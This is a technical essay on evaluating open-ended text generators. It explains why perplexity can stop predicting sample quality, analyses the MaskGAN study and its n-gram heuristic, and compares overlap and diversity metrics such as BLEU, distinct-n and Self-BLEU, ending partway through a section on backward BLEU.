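# Choosing n-gram overlap metrics for open-ended text generators when perplexity no longer predicts sample quality

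## Why perplexity and the quality of generated text can come apart

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens, so "in the end" is a 3-gram. N-gram overlap metrics score machine-written text by counting how many of its n-grams also occur in a body of real text. Researchers use them mainly for open-ended generation, where there is no single correct output, such as writing a story, a review or a news item from scratch. A machine translation can be compared with human translations of the same sentence, but a generated story has no such reference.

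Most developers of language models start with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that people have already written. Perplexity takes little compute and needs no human raters. But predicting text is a different task from writing it, and a model can do well at one and poorly at the other.

### From probabilities to text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tokens. Tokens are the units in which the model handles text: words, pieces of words or single characters, all from a fixed vocabulary. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they build up the probability of a text from left to right, one token at a time. For a text of m tokens,

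p(w₁ … wₘ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₘ | w₁ … wₘ₋₁)

where p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. Training consists of showing the model real text and adjusting its parameters so that the token that actually comes next receives more probability. This is maximum-likelihood training. It also goes by the name of teacher forcing, because the model always predicts from a real prefix (the tokens so far) and never from its own output.

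To generate text, the program computes the probability of each possible next token, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. A text generated this way is called a sample. Greedy decoding instead takes the most probable token at each step.

Temperature, θ, controls how strongly sampling favors the most probable tokens. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/θ and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as θ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

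Low temperatures usually produce safer but less varied sentences, so we need to distinguish a generator's quality, which is how good each sample is on its own, from its diversity, which is how much the samples differ from one another. A generator that has narrowed to a few outputs or patterns suffers from mode collapse, though each sample may still be excellent.

### Held-out perplexity

Held-out perplexity, or validation perplexity, is the exponential of a model's average surprise per token on real text that it did not see in training. The surprise at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

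perplexity = exp( −(1/m) × Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Suppose the held-out text is "the cat slept". The model gives "the" a probability of 1/2 at the start, "cat" 1/4 after "the", and "slept" 1/8 after "the cat". The three surprises are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Their mean is 1.39, and its exponential is the perplexity, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes perplexity as the geometric mean of the number of real choices at each step. The best possible perplexity is 1, and the perplexity is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a token that occurs in the text.

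Nothing in the formula refers to text that the model has written.

### Good perplexity with bad samples, and the reverse

The standard demonstration that perplexity and sample quality can diverge comes from work on images. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) argued that likelihood, from which perplexity is computed, is largely independent of how a model's samples look when the data have many dimensions. Their main example, which they credit to an earlier paper by van den Oord and Dambre, applies to text with little change.

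Take a good language model p with a held-out perplexity of 20, and let q be a generator of random tokens. Now build a third generator that makes one weighted random choice before each document. With probability 0.01 it writes the document with p, and with probability 0.99 it writes it with q. The probability that this mixture gives to a document x is

0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x) ≥ 0.01 p(x)

and taking logarithms shows that the mixture's log-probability lies at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, below that of p. The loss applies to the whole document, however long it is. Over 1,000 tokens it comes to 0.0046 nats per token, and perplexity rises from 20 to about 20.1. Ninety-nine samples in every hundred are gibberish. A developer choosing by perplexity would still prefer this generator to an honest model with a perplexity of 20.5.

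The same mixture's perplexity could be as high as 21.9 on texts of 50 tokens and 31.7 on texts of ten tokens, so the mixture is easier to detect on short texts. The small increase in perplexity on long texts also depends on the generator choosing between p and q once per document. If it chose again at every token, it could lose up to 4.6 nats per token, and its perplexity could rise a hundredfold.

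A second calculation by Theis and colleagues shows that the mixture incurs nearly all of its 4.6-nat penalty on the first token of the test document. Given some text x, the mixture's weight on the good model p is σ(ln p(x) − ln q(x) − ln 99), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each token has a negative log-probability of 10.8 nats under the noise model q, which picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, compared with about 3.0 nats for a typical token of real text under p. The weight on p is therefore already about 0.96 after one token of real text, and it exceeds 0.9999 after two. From then on, the mixture predicts real text almost exactly as p does.

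A generator can also produce excellent samples and have poor perplexity. For example, one that always writes the same flawless sentence gives zero probability to all other text, so its perplexity on that text is infinite. Similarly, a lookup table of training images produces convincing images but has poor likelihood on new ones.

If the generator repeats the flawless sentence 99% of the time, in place of the noise, and samples from p otherwise, its perplexity is again about 20.1. Nearly every sample now reads perfectly, but the samples have almost no diversity. Generators with the same perplexity can therefore produce gibberish, write well and with variety, or suffer from mode collapse.

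Nobody trains such mixtures on purpose, and some evidence suggests that likelihood and sample quality improve together in ordinary models. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which image models with better likelihoods were also better at fooling human observers. But the study used small image patches, and all of its models had the same training objective. Theis and colleagues warned that the correlation may disappear when the comparison includes models with different objectives. This warning applies to any comparison between a maximum-likelihood model and a generator trained in some other way.

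Ordinary language models show the gap too, because the sampling method affects the text but not held-out perplexity. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) had GPT-2 continue Wikipedia passages under several decoding methods. The model's perplexity on that corpus was a respectable 37.5, but under greedy decoding it fell into loops, repeating "The blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans". A score for repeated 4-grams was 0.90 for greedy decoding, 0.16 for sampling at temperature 1.2 and 0.03 for human text. The continuations contained 7,833 distinct tokens with greedy decoding, 25,225 at temperature 1.2 and 28,739 when written by humans. Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, also found that how closely generated text follows the statistics of natural language depends heavily on both the architecture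 and the generation strategy.

Perplexity can also favour the less accurate of two models, because it depends on confidence as well as correctness. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analysed a task with two possible answers, in which a model is right a fraction a of the time and always gives its chosen answer the probability c. Its log perplexity is −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c). A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.65. One that is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a perplexity of 2.01, because it gives the right answer a probability of only 0.01 whenever it is wrong. Selecting by perplexity would pick the first model, although the second would write the right answer more often under greedy decoding.

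Perplexity can also miss damage from compression, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that compression seems to add roughly symmetric noise to a model's log-probabilities. This noise mostly cancels in the average, so perplexity barely changes while the generated text steadily degrades. The cancellation is not exact, because rescaling the noisy probabilities to sum to one raises perplexity slightly. The paper also offers Gaussian noise only as an analogy for compression and does not prove that the analogy is accurate.

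### Exposure bias, and the dispute about it

Around 2018, the usual explanation for the gap between perplexity and sample quality was exposure bias. A model trained by teacher forcing learns only to continue real prefixes, but it generates text by continuing its own. One odd token produces a prefix unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next prediction worse, and the errors compound. Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai (2018), in *MaskGAN*, gave this as a reason to train text generators adversarially, against a second network that tries to tell real text from generated text. The noise mixture is an extreme case of this mismatch, since it predicts almost perfectly after two tokens of real text but produces only more noise after two tokens of its own noise. Whether trained models come anywhere near that extreme was still an open question.

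In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether a language model's errors compound as it generates text. They gave a transformer prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, either from real Wikipedia text or from the model itself, and compared the next 20 tokens. If errors compounded, real prefixes should have helped a great deal, and more so as the prefixes grew longer. Instead, they improved overlap scores such as BLEU by about 1% at most, and the gain did not grow appreciably with length. On a scale of 0 to 5, human raters gave continuations of real 20-token prefixes 3.74 for quality and continuations of the model's own prefixes 3.72. With 60-token prefixes, the scores were 3.61 and 3.59. Shuffling the words of a real prefix did more harm, lowering BLEU by 6% to 10%, but the output returned towards normal text as the model continued, which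 they called self-recovery. They acknowledged that a model that ignored its prefix altogether would pass their test easily and still write terribly.

Arora and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion, that errors compound during generation. They used a result from imitation learning, the study of programs that learn by copying an expert. If a model makes an average error of ε per token on real prefixes, its total error over T tokens of generated text lies between Tε, when nothing compounds, and T²ε in the worst case. They measured near-quadratic growth in total error over continuations of up to 512 tokens. Log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on real prefixes but only 0.4003 with the error during generation.

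The two experiments are hard to compare. Arora et al. studied much longer texts, so they were more likely to detect an effect that builds up slowly. But they measured error as departure from another GPT-2 model, fine-tuned on the same corpus. He et al. used real text and human raters for part of their evidence, over short stretches of text.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that next-token training with the logarithmic loss need not get worse as sequences get longer, provided that the family of models contains the process that produced the data and the total reward for a sequence stays within a fixed range. Real language models almost certainly don't meet the first condition. When it isn't met, Rohatgi and Block (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, the error of next-token prediction relative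 to the best model in the family grows with sequence length.

A model fit by maximum likelihood can be far from the best available generator even without exposure bias. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) gives an example in which one parameter serves two contexts, a common one and a rare one that appears once in H sequences, where H is the sequence length. The rare context hardly affects how close the model's distribution is to the true one, but its log loss adds up over all H tokens, so maximum likelihood moves the parameter to suit it at the expense of the common context. Tokens in the example do not depend on earlier tokens, so bad prefixes cannot be the cause. The paper describes the practical importance of exposure bias as debated, but its result does not depend on how that debate is settled.

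### Generative perplexity and its missing constant

Generative perplexity evaluates a generator's own samples, which held-out perplexity does not. It is the perplexity of those samples under a second, fixed language model, usually GPT-2 Large. It has become the standard metric for diffusion language models, which start from a fully corrupted sequence and refine many positions in parallel. The exact probability that these models assign to a given text generally can't be computed, so neither can their exact held-out perplexity.

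The two perplexities look alike, and Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, set them side by side to show how they differ. Let P be the distribution of real text, G the distribution of a generator's samples, R an autoregressive language model and L the length of a text in tokens:

ln held-out perplexity = (1/L) × ( H(P) + KL(P‖R) )

ln generative perplexity = (1/L) × ( H(G) + KL(G‖R) )

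R is the model under test in the first line. In the second line, R is the fixed scorer and G is the model under test. H is entropy, the average surprise of a predictor that knows the distribution exactly. Varied text has high entropy, and a generator that always produces the same output has zero entropy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra surprise from predicting with R when the text follows another distribution. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

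H(P) depends only on the test text, so it is the same for every model evaluated on that text. Any difference in held-out perplexity therefore comes from KL(P‖R), and a lower score means a closer fit. Generative perplexity also depends on H(G), which varies between generators, so a lower score may mean that the samples are closer to the scorer's distribution or only that they are less varied.

Suppose the scorer assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to three texts, each treated as one token. A generator that reproduces these proportions has a generative perplexity of 2.83, while one that writes the first text every time gets a better (lower) score of 2. In general, a generator gets the lowest possible generative perplexity by always producing the scorer's most probable text, and simple samplers can exploit this weakness in the metric without any training.

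The direction of the KL divergence is another reason perplexity can fail to predict sample quality. KL(P‖R) is an average over real text, so it becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to something people do write, but it rises very little when the model gives some probability to nonsense. KL(G‖R) is an average over samples, so it grows when a generator writes text that is improbable under the scorer, but not when the generator leaves out things people write. The two measures therefore rank the two constructed generators in opposite orders. The noise mixture has a held-out perplexity of 20.1, but its generative perplexity is in the tens of thousands if the scorer's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. The generator with one flawless sentence has an infinite held-out perplexity but can have a very low generative perplexity.

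Much smaller losses of diversity also lower generative perplexity. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generative Frontiers* that if the text's divergence from the scorer's distribution stays fixed and its entropy falls by δ nats per token, generative perplexity falls by a factor of e^δ. A drop of 0.2 nats therefore cuts generative perplexity by 18%. Modest changes in temperature reversed their ranking of three diffusion models.

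Generative perplexity is also erratic on single texts. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 Large to score 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles as if a generator had written them. The average perplexity was 412, raised by a few extreme values. When they repeated the last ten tokens of each passage twelve times, the average fell to 4.8, and the score improved for essentially every passage. Part of the drop was due to length, since longer texts score lower anyway. In one example, two sentences about the emperor Nero scored 77 and 188 separately and 61 when joined.

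### Where held-out perplexity remains a sound guide

Held-out perplexity has an advantage over generative perplexity because its H(P) term is fixed, but this holds only when the models are tested on the same text, with the same preprocessing and tokenization. Suppose two models each assign a document a total negative log-likelihood of 3,000 nats. If one splits the document into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their perplexities are 20.1 and 10.1, although they predict the document equally well. The Gradient's *Evaluation Metrics for Language Modeling* warns against comparing character-level with word-level models for this reason. It adds that reports should state the context length, since a longer context generally reduces a model's uncertainty about the next token.

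Perplexity comparisons should also be between models of the same kind. Diffusion models typically have only a bound on the likelihood, and Pynadath and colleagues note that the looseness of the bound varies between formulations. A gap between two such bounds may therefore come only from a difference in looseness.

Within these limits, for instance between two checkpoints of one autoregressive model, a lower held-out perplexity means a closer fit to the test text. For large models that developers will go on to fine-tune, Pynadath and colleagues consider likelihood a useful proxy for later performance. They recommend measuring the generated text directly for models the size of the smallest GPT-2, about 150 million parameters, because these usually aren't fine-tuned later.

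## How to tell that perplexity has stopped guiding model choice

Fedus and colleagues stopped using perplexity partway through their work on MaskGAN, after they found that lowering it by about a point didn't noticeably improve their samples. Later, perplexity on real text rose to 400 while the samples stayed about as good as before, and human raters preferred the generator with the worse perplexity. Other developers may see any of these signs, but some are stronger evidence than others.

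### Training a generator to fill in blanks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. The discriminator learns to estimate the probability that a sample is real rather than generated, and the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator rates as real. With images, the discriminator's error signal can pass back through the image into the generator, because a pixel can change by a tiny amount. A word can't, so GANs for text often use reinforcement learning, which treats the discriminator's estimate as a reward and raises the probability of tokens that received high rewards. This signal is noisy, and a single reward for a whole sentence doesn't show which words lowered it.

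MaskGAN makes the task easier by turning it into a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Fedus and colleagues deleted part of a real text, and the generator filled the gap from left to right, using the remaining text as context. The discriminator scored every token separately, so the generator received a reward for each word. The discriminator also needed the text with its blanks as input. Without it, a phrase such as "the director director guided the series" is ambiguous, because the original might have been "the associate director guided" or "the director expertly guided". The discriminator then gave both words the same probability of being real and did not penalize the generator properly. A third network, the critic, predicted future rewards, which cut the variance of the training signal by an order of magnitude.

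When the whole text is blank, filling it in is ordinary language modelling, and the MaskGAN paper generates text from scratch this way. It compares MaskGAN with two models with the same number of parameters at generation time. MaskMLE learned the same fill-in-the-blank task by maximum likelihood, and LM was the plain language model that MaskGAN and MaskMLE both started from. The training data were the Penn Treebank, a news corpus with 930,000 training words, and the first 40 words of IMDB film reviews, which total about 3 million words.

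### Two changes in perplexity

Before the adversarial stage, Fedus and colleagues pretrained with maximum likelihood and still picked the model with the lowest validation perplexity on the blank-filling task from a sweep of 500 runs. With half of the words blanked out, the pretrained models had perplexities of 55.3 on the Penn Treebank and 87.1 on IMDB.

Some GAN settings then lowered validation perplexity by about one more point. The samples did not improve considerably, so the researchers stopped trying to reduce perplexity. They report no measurement of sample quality for these runs, and a gain this small would be hard to see in the samples. Going from 55.3 to 54.3 lowers the average surprise by 0.018 nats per token, or less than 0.4 nats over a 20-word snippet. This is a good reason not to keep tuning for the last point of perplexity, but only weak evidence that perplexity no longer predicts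 sample quality.

The rise to 400 is harder to dismiss. During GAN training, perplexity on real validation text fell slightly and then climbed steadily, while the researchers judged that sample quality remained "relatively consistent". They don't say which dataset the 400 refers to, but even from the plain language model's 105.6 on IMDB, it would be an increase of 1.3 nats per token. They hypothesized that the generator was dropping possibilities near the ends of sequences, which would raise perplexity sharply but leave no visible flaw in any one sample.

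A rise in perplexity can also be a real warning. In another run, a 4-gram metric improved dramatically while validation perplexity became extremely bad. The samples were readable, but they began "It is a great movie", "It s a great film" and "It s not the best movie", and the generator had lost most of its diversity. Anyone who ignored perplexity and followed the 4-gram metric would have chosen this model. Fedus and colleagues used this example to show that n-gram statistics are crude proxies for quality.

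### The score that replaced perplexity

The replacement was a heuristic inspired by BLEU, a machine-translation metric based on the n-grams that a translation shares with reference translations. For several small values of n, Fedus and colleagues counted the unique n-grams in the generator's output that also occurred in the validation corpus. They then took the geometric average of the counts:

score = (C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₖ)^(1/k)

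where each C is the count for one value of n and k is the number of values. Each n-gram counts only once, however often the generator writes it, so the score rewards variety as well as overlap, and the geometric average penalises a generator that does very badly at any one value of n. The researchers then searched for architectures and hyperparameters (settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate) that improved their heuristic metrics.

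They don't specify the values of n or the number of samples, so nobody can reproduce the score or compare another model with theirs. The number of samples matters because a generator that writes more text will usually produce more matching n-grams. They also don't report the score for any model.

Fedus and colleagues looked for metrics that they "believe will be correlated with human-evaluation", but they did not test this belief. Elsewhere in the study they doubted BLEU, citing earlier evidence that it does not necessarily track sample quality, and they expected the link to be weaker still for blank-filling, where many answers are valid. Counting matches against a whole corpus partly addresses this objection, because it does not assume one correct answer. Testing the heuristic would have required raters to compare GANs with high and low scores, but the raters compared the finished MaskGAN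 with other kinds of model.

### Predictable samples and repeated phrases

The study reports two other automatic measures. For IMDB, the researchers calculated the perplexity of the samples under the language model that both MaskGAN and MaskMLE started from. MaskGAN's samples scored 108.3 and MaskMLE's 273.1. The researchers took this as a sign that MaskMLE suffers from exposure bias, and that MaskGAN is more robust because it runs on its own output during training.

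Lost diversity could also explain part of the gap, since less varied samples score better on generative perplexity. The measure can be badly wrong even when researchers also check diversity. Franca and Tong's untrained samplers produce ungrammatical word lists or repeating loops, yet they matched or beat trained diffusion models on both generative perplexity and unigram entropy, which measures how evenly a text spreads its tokens over the vocabulary. MaskGAN's score of 108.3 is therefore not enough by itself to conclude that its samples were more fluent.

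MaskGAN's samples did repeat themselves more. The researchers measured the percentage of unique n-grams in a set of samples from each model:

| Share that is unique | MaskGAN | MaskMLE | LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-grams | 38.2% | 43.6% | 40.6% |
| 3-grams | 70.7% | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| 4-grams | 88.2% | 92.6% | 91.9% |

11.8% of MaskGAN's 4-grams were repeats, compared with 7.4% for MaskMLE. No two complete samples from any model were identical, so this mode collapse was mild.

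It is unclear which samples these figures describe. Fedus and colleagues refer to 10,000 IMDB reviews of 40 words each in the body of the paper, but to 1,000 Penn Treebank snippets of 20 words each in the table's caption. The first set would contain 370,000 4-grams and the second 17,000. Because repeats become more common as text accumulates, the percentages are of little use as a benchmark for other generators, although the comparison between the three models still holds if their sets were the same size.

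Lowering the temperature also makes samples more predictable and less varied, and *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) found that doing this with a maximum-likelihood model brings similar gains.

### What the raters preferred

Paid raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw two texts without knowing their sources and chose the better one, or neither, on grammaticality, topicality and overall quality. The researchers drew 100 texts from each model and collected 300 ratings for each pair of models. The table gives the results for overall quality, including a comparison with SeqGAN, an earlier text GAN. The last column gives the result of a sign test calculated from the published percentages.

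| Dataset | First model | Second model | Preferred first | Preferred second | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | MaskGAN | MaskMLE | 44.3% | 18.3% | 5.7 |
| IMDB | MaskGAN | LM | 58.0% | 15.7% | 8.5 |
| IMDB | Real reviews | MaskGAN | 62.3% | 16.7% | 8.9 |
| Penn Treebank | MaskGAN | MaskMLE | 35.0% | 26.3% | 1.9 |
| Penn Treebank | MaskGAN | LM | 35.3% | 27.3% | 1.8 |
| Penn Treebank | MaskGAN | SeqGAN | 37.0% | 32.0% | 1.0 |

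A sign test leaves out the ratings of "neither" and asks whether the remaining split could easily have come from tossing a fair coin. If a ratings favour one model and b favour the other, then

z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur less than 5% of the time if raters had no real preference. On IMDB, 133 ratings favoured MaskGAN and 55 favoured MaskMLE, so z = 78/√188 = 5.7. Chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in ten million tries. On the Penn Treebank the split was 105 to 79, so z = 26/√184 = 1.9, just short of the threshold.

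The test assumes that the ratings are independent, which they probably weren't. With 300 ratings and 100 texts per model, each text presumably received about three ratings, and people who read the same text tend to agree. According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a group of perfectly correlated scores counts as one independent observation. If every group of three ratings had been unanimous, the effective sample size would fall to a third and z would shrink by a factor of √3, to 3.3 on IMDB and 1.1 on the Penn Treebank. In this worst case, the IMDB result would still be significant, but the Penn Treebank result could easily be due to chance.

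MaskGAN's advantage over MaskMLE on the Penn Treebank was mostly grammatical. Raters preferred it for grammaticality by 44.7% to 28.0% (z = 3.4), but for topicality by only 33.3% to 28.3% (z = 1.1). *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a finding that Mechanical Turk raters tend to judge generated text more by its form than its content. Overall ratings may therefore partly reflect grammar.

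The IMDB ratings are the study's best evidence that perplexity had stopped tracking quality, because raters preferred MaskGAN's samples to MaskMLE's even though MaskGAN's reported perplexity on real text was much higher. But raters who see two texts at a time can't notice that a generator produces nearly the same text every time, so one with severe mode collapse could easily win this comparison.

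### The same pattern in larger models

Perplexity and readers' preferences can also diverge in modern language models. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models on just 2,000 passages until the training loss was almost zero, which they call hyperfitting. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, perplexity on real text rose from 36 to 389. Yet the share of its 96-token continuations that annotators rated at least as good as the original text rose from 35.0% to 50.1%. The hyperfitted model put about 74% of the probability on its top choice of next token, up from 48%, and stayed just as confident when it was wrong, so its perplexity was very high whatever the quality of its text.

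Those percentages are for greedy decoding, which makes ordinary models fall into loops. When the researchers instead sampled from the original Llama model's more probable tokens, it scored 50.5%, slightly better than the hyperfitted model. The hyperfitted model was ahead only on longer continuations of 224 tokens, by 42.9% to 38.5%. The original model's perplexity was 36 with either decoding method, but it scored 35.0% with greedy decoding and 50.5% with sampling.

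Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Temperature*, tested whether hyperfitting merely has the same effect as lowering the temperature. They lowered the temperature of the original TinyLlama model to about 0.59, where its predictions were as concentrated as those of the hyperfitted version. In the original model's text, 40% of the tokens were distinct, compared with 68% for the hyperfitted model. This result was partly inevitable, because temperature doesn't change which token is most probable and so can't change greedy output. The study measured variety and repetition, not whether readers liked the text.

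*LIMA* (2023) reports a similar divergence in a chatbot fine-tuned on 1,000 curated examples. As training went on, perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose, and so did response quality as graded by ChatGPT. The researchers therefore chose checkpoints (saved versions of the model) by hand, using 50 examples.

### Where perplexity still ranks models correctly

Perplexity can still help in choosing training settings for one base model, even when it is a weaker guide for choosing between base models. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned models with many learning rates and batch sizes on four business tasks and had GPT-5.5 grade the output. When the base model, dataset and fine-tuning method were fixed, lower validation loss (the logarithm of perplexity) went with higher quality, with rank correlations between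 −0.38 and −0.88. Across nine base models from the Qwen and Llama families, the correlation was only −0.35. On some tasks, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but received worse grades. These conditions favoured validation loss, because the training examples had been rewritten until they passed the same kind of grading.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in pretraining, validation loss predicted performance on other benchmarks regardless of model size or training strategy. However, the researchers scored some of those benchmarks by the probability the model gave the correct answer. That is also a likelihood measure, so it should follow validation loss more closely than the quality of generated text does.

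Validation loss seems less reliable for deciding when to stop a fine-tuning run. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compared checkpoints within each run. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was on average 0.70 percentage points less accurate than the last one in 60 runs on mathematical problems, and 0.96 points less accurate in 12 runs on commonsense questions. Choosing checkpoints by the accuracy of their generated answers was better than choosing by loss, but not clearly better than keeping the last checkpoint.

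Choosing by validation loss would have hurt the agents in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) more, lowering task success by 2.1 to 6.7 points. Loss was lowest after the first pass through the data in 10 of 11 runs, but success always peaked on the third pass or later. O'Neill and colleagues saw no such benefit from longer training. After about two passes, validation loss got worse, quality did not improve, and the models became worse at following general instructions. A grader can mark the outputs of all these tasks as right or wrong, or at least as meeting a specification, so the results are only indirect evidence about stories or reviews.

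### A checklist for other models

1. Check that the perplexities are comparable, with the same test text and tokenization. If the models come from different families or had different training objectives, perplexity may well rank them wrongly, so look at samples from the start.

2. Choose two models with a clear gap in perplexity and read samples from both under the same decoding settings. A one-point gap at a perplexity of 55 is too small to tell you much. Repeat the comparison with another decoding method, since the Llama results changed completely between greedy decoding and sampling.

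3. Plot validation perplexity over training beside a quality rating of samples from the same checkpoints. If perplexity rises substantially while the ratings hold steady or improve, it is a poor guide to when to stop.

4. Run a blind comparison between the model with the best perplexity and the one whose samples look best, and apply a sign test to the decided ratings. If the true preference is as small as the one on the Penn Treebank, an 80% chance of a significant result takes about 390 decided ratings. With the same share of "neither" answers, that means about 640 ratings in total, each on a different pair of texts.

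5. Measure repeated n-grams in a fixed number of samples of fixed length from each model. If readers prefer the model with the worse perplexity and its samples are just as varied, stop using perplexity to choose between models of these kinds. If its samples are less varied, the preference may only reflect a narrower generator, and you need to compare the models at equal diversity.

6. Keep tracking perplexity as an alarm, and read a large batch of samples whenever it jumps. In *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026), researchers working on a diffusion language model stopped one stage of training at the first checkpoint whose validation perplexity was more than 15% above its starting value. When they trained for longer, perplexity sometimes fell again, but the lost diversity did not come back.

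## Choosing which n-grams to count and against which text

MaskGAN counts the unique n-grams that its samples share with validation text. One could instead measure the share of all n-grams that match, or compare the samples with the training text. Different counts can rank the same two generators in opposite orders.

### Two generators and two winners

Suppose the validation text is two sentences, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog sat on the rug". Generator A writes "the cat sat on the rug" twice. Generator B writes "the dog sat on the mat" and "a cat slept on the rug".

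Each generator has written ten bigrams (2-grams). All of A's occur in the validation text, but only seven of B's do, because the text doesn't contain "a cat", "cat slept" or "slept on". A's share of matching bigrams is therefore higher, at 100% compared with 70% for B.

If we count each matching bigram only once, A has five ("the cat", "cat sat", "sat on", "on the" and "the rug") and B has six ("the dog", "dog sat", "sat on", "on the", "the mat" and "the rug"), so B now scores higher.

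A gets a perfect share from one safe sentence, and repeating that sentence does not lower the share. B misses three matches because the short validation text happens not to cover one of its good sentences.

### Clipped precision, BLEU and corpus-BLEU

The share of a generator's n-grams that match the reference text is its precision. BLEU uses a modified version, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) describe in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*. For a single sentence it is

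pₙ = Σ min( c(g), r(g) ) / Σ c(g)

where the sums run over the different n-grams g in the sentence, c(g) is the number of times the sentence contains g, and r(g) is the largest number of times that g occurs in any one reference. Taking the smaller of the two numbers is known as clipping. Without it, "the the the the the the" would have a perfect unigram precision of 6/6 against the validation text above. No validation sentence contains "the" more than twice, so clipping cuts the precision to 2/6. BLEU then takes a geometric average of the precisions, usually for n = 1 to 4, and lowers the result for text that is shorter than its references.

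Clipping only penalises repetition within a sentence. Generator A could write its sentence 10,000 times and keep a bigram precision of 100%.

For open-ended text, researchers use a whole body of real text as the reference for every sample. In *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, Nadeem, Cho and colleagues (2020) define corpus-BLEU as the average

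corpus-BLEU(S, R) = (1/|S|) × Σ BLEU(s, R)

over every sample s in the set S, where R is the set of real texts. They used 10,000 samples and 10,000 real texts.

The corpus_bleu function in NLTK, a Python library for language processing, adds up the n-gram matches and totals for all texts before dividing, as the original BLEU did. It does not average the scores of separate texts, as its name might suggest. Suppose one sample has 5 bigrams that all match, and another has 20 bigrams of which 5 match. The average of the two precisions is 0.63, but the pooled precision is 10/25, or 0.40.

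### Counting unique n-grams

The count that Fedus and colleagues used is the size of the overlap between two sets:

Cₙ = | Gₙ(S) ∩ Gₙ(R) |

Gₙ(S) is the set of distinct n-grams in the samples, and Gₙ(R) is the set for the reference text. Sample n-grams that don't appear in the reference text don't lower the score. A program that strung the validation text's seven words together at random would eventually write all eight of the text's distinct bigrams and reach the maximum score. The count therefore works best alongside precision, which falls when a generator writes nonsense.

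The share of unique n-grams, often called distinct-n, needs no reference text:

distinct-n = | Gₙ(S) | / (number of n-grams in S, including repeats)

Generator A has a distinct-2 of 5/10. Generator B has 9/10, because only "on the" occurs twice in its text. Random tokens would score close to 1, so distinct-n does not measure quality. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, a 2025 survey, notes that most diversity measures count n-grams in some way, and advises using them only with other criteria, because more diverse text can be less clear.

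Researchers also apply the same calculation to one text at a time. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes a repetition score that measures the portion of duplicate n-grams within a single generated sequence. This score detects loops but not mode collapse. Neither of A's sentences repeats a bigram internally, so A would get a perfect score.

Distinct-n also measures wording rather than meaning. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked crowd workers to write sets of replies with either high or low diversity of content, and to vary the wording in both. One low-diversity set, written in reply to a question about what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes, included "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". Distinct-n, averaged over n = 1 to 5, did not separate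 the two kinds of set, although human raters could.

### Self-BLEU and backward BLEU

Self-BLEU compares a generator's samples with one another. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Texygen*, a benchmarking platform for text generators, as a way to detect mode collapse:

Self-BLEU(S) = (1/|S|) × Σ BLEU(s, S without s)

A low score means the samples have little wording in common. If we use bigram precision in place of full BLEU, A scores 1.0 because its two sentences match completely. B scores 0.2 because its two sentences share only "on the". Random tokens would again score very well. Researchers still use the measure for new kinds of generator. *Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (2025), for example, reports it for a diffusion language model, with n-grams up to length four, alongside generative perplexity and entropy.

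Backward BLEU instead swaps the roles of real and generated text. It scores each real text with the samples as references:

backward BLEU = (1/|R|) × Σ BLEU(r, S)

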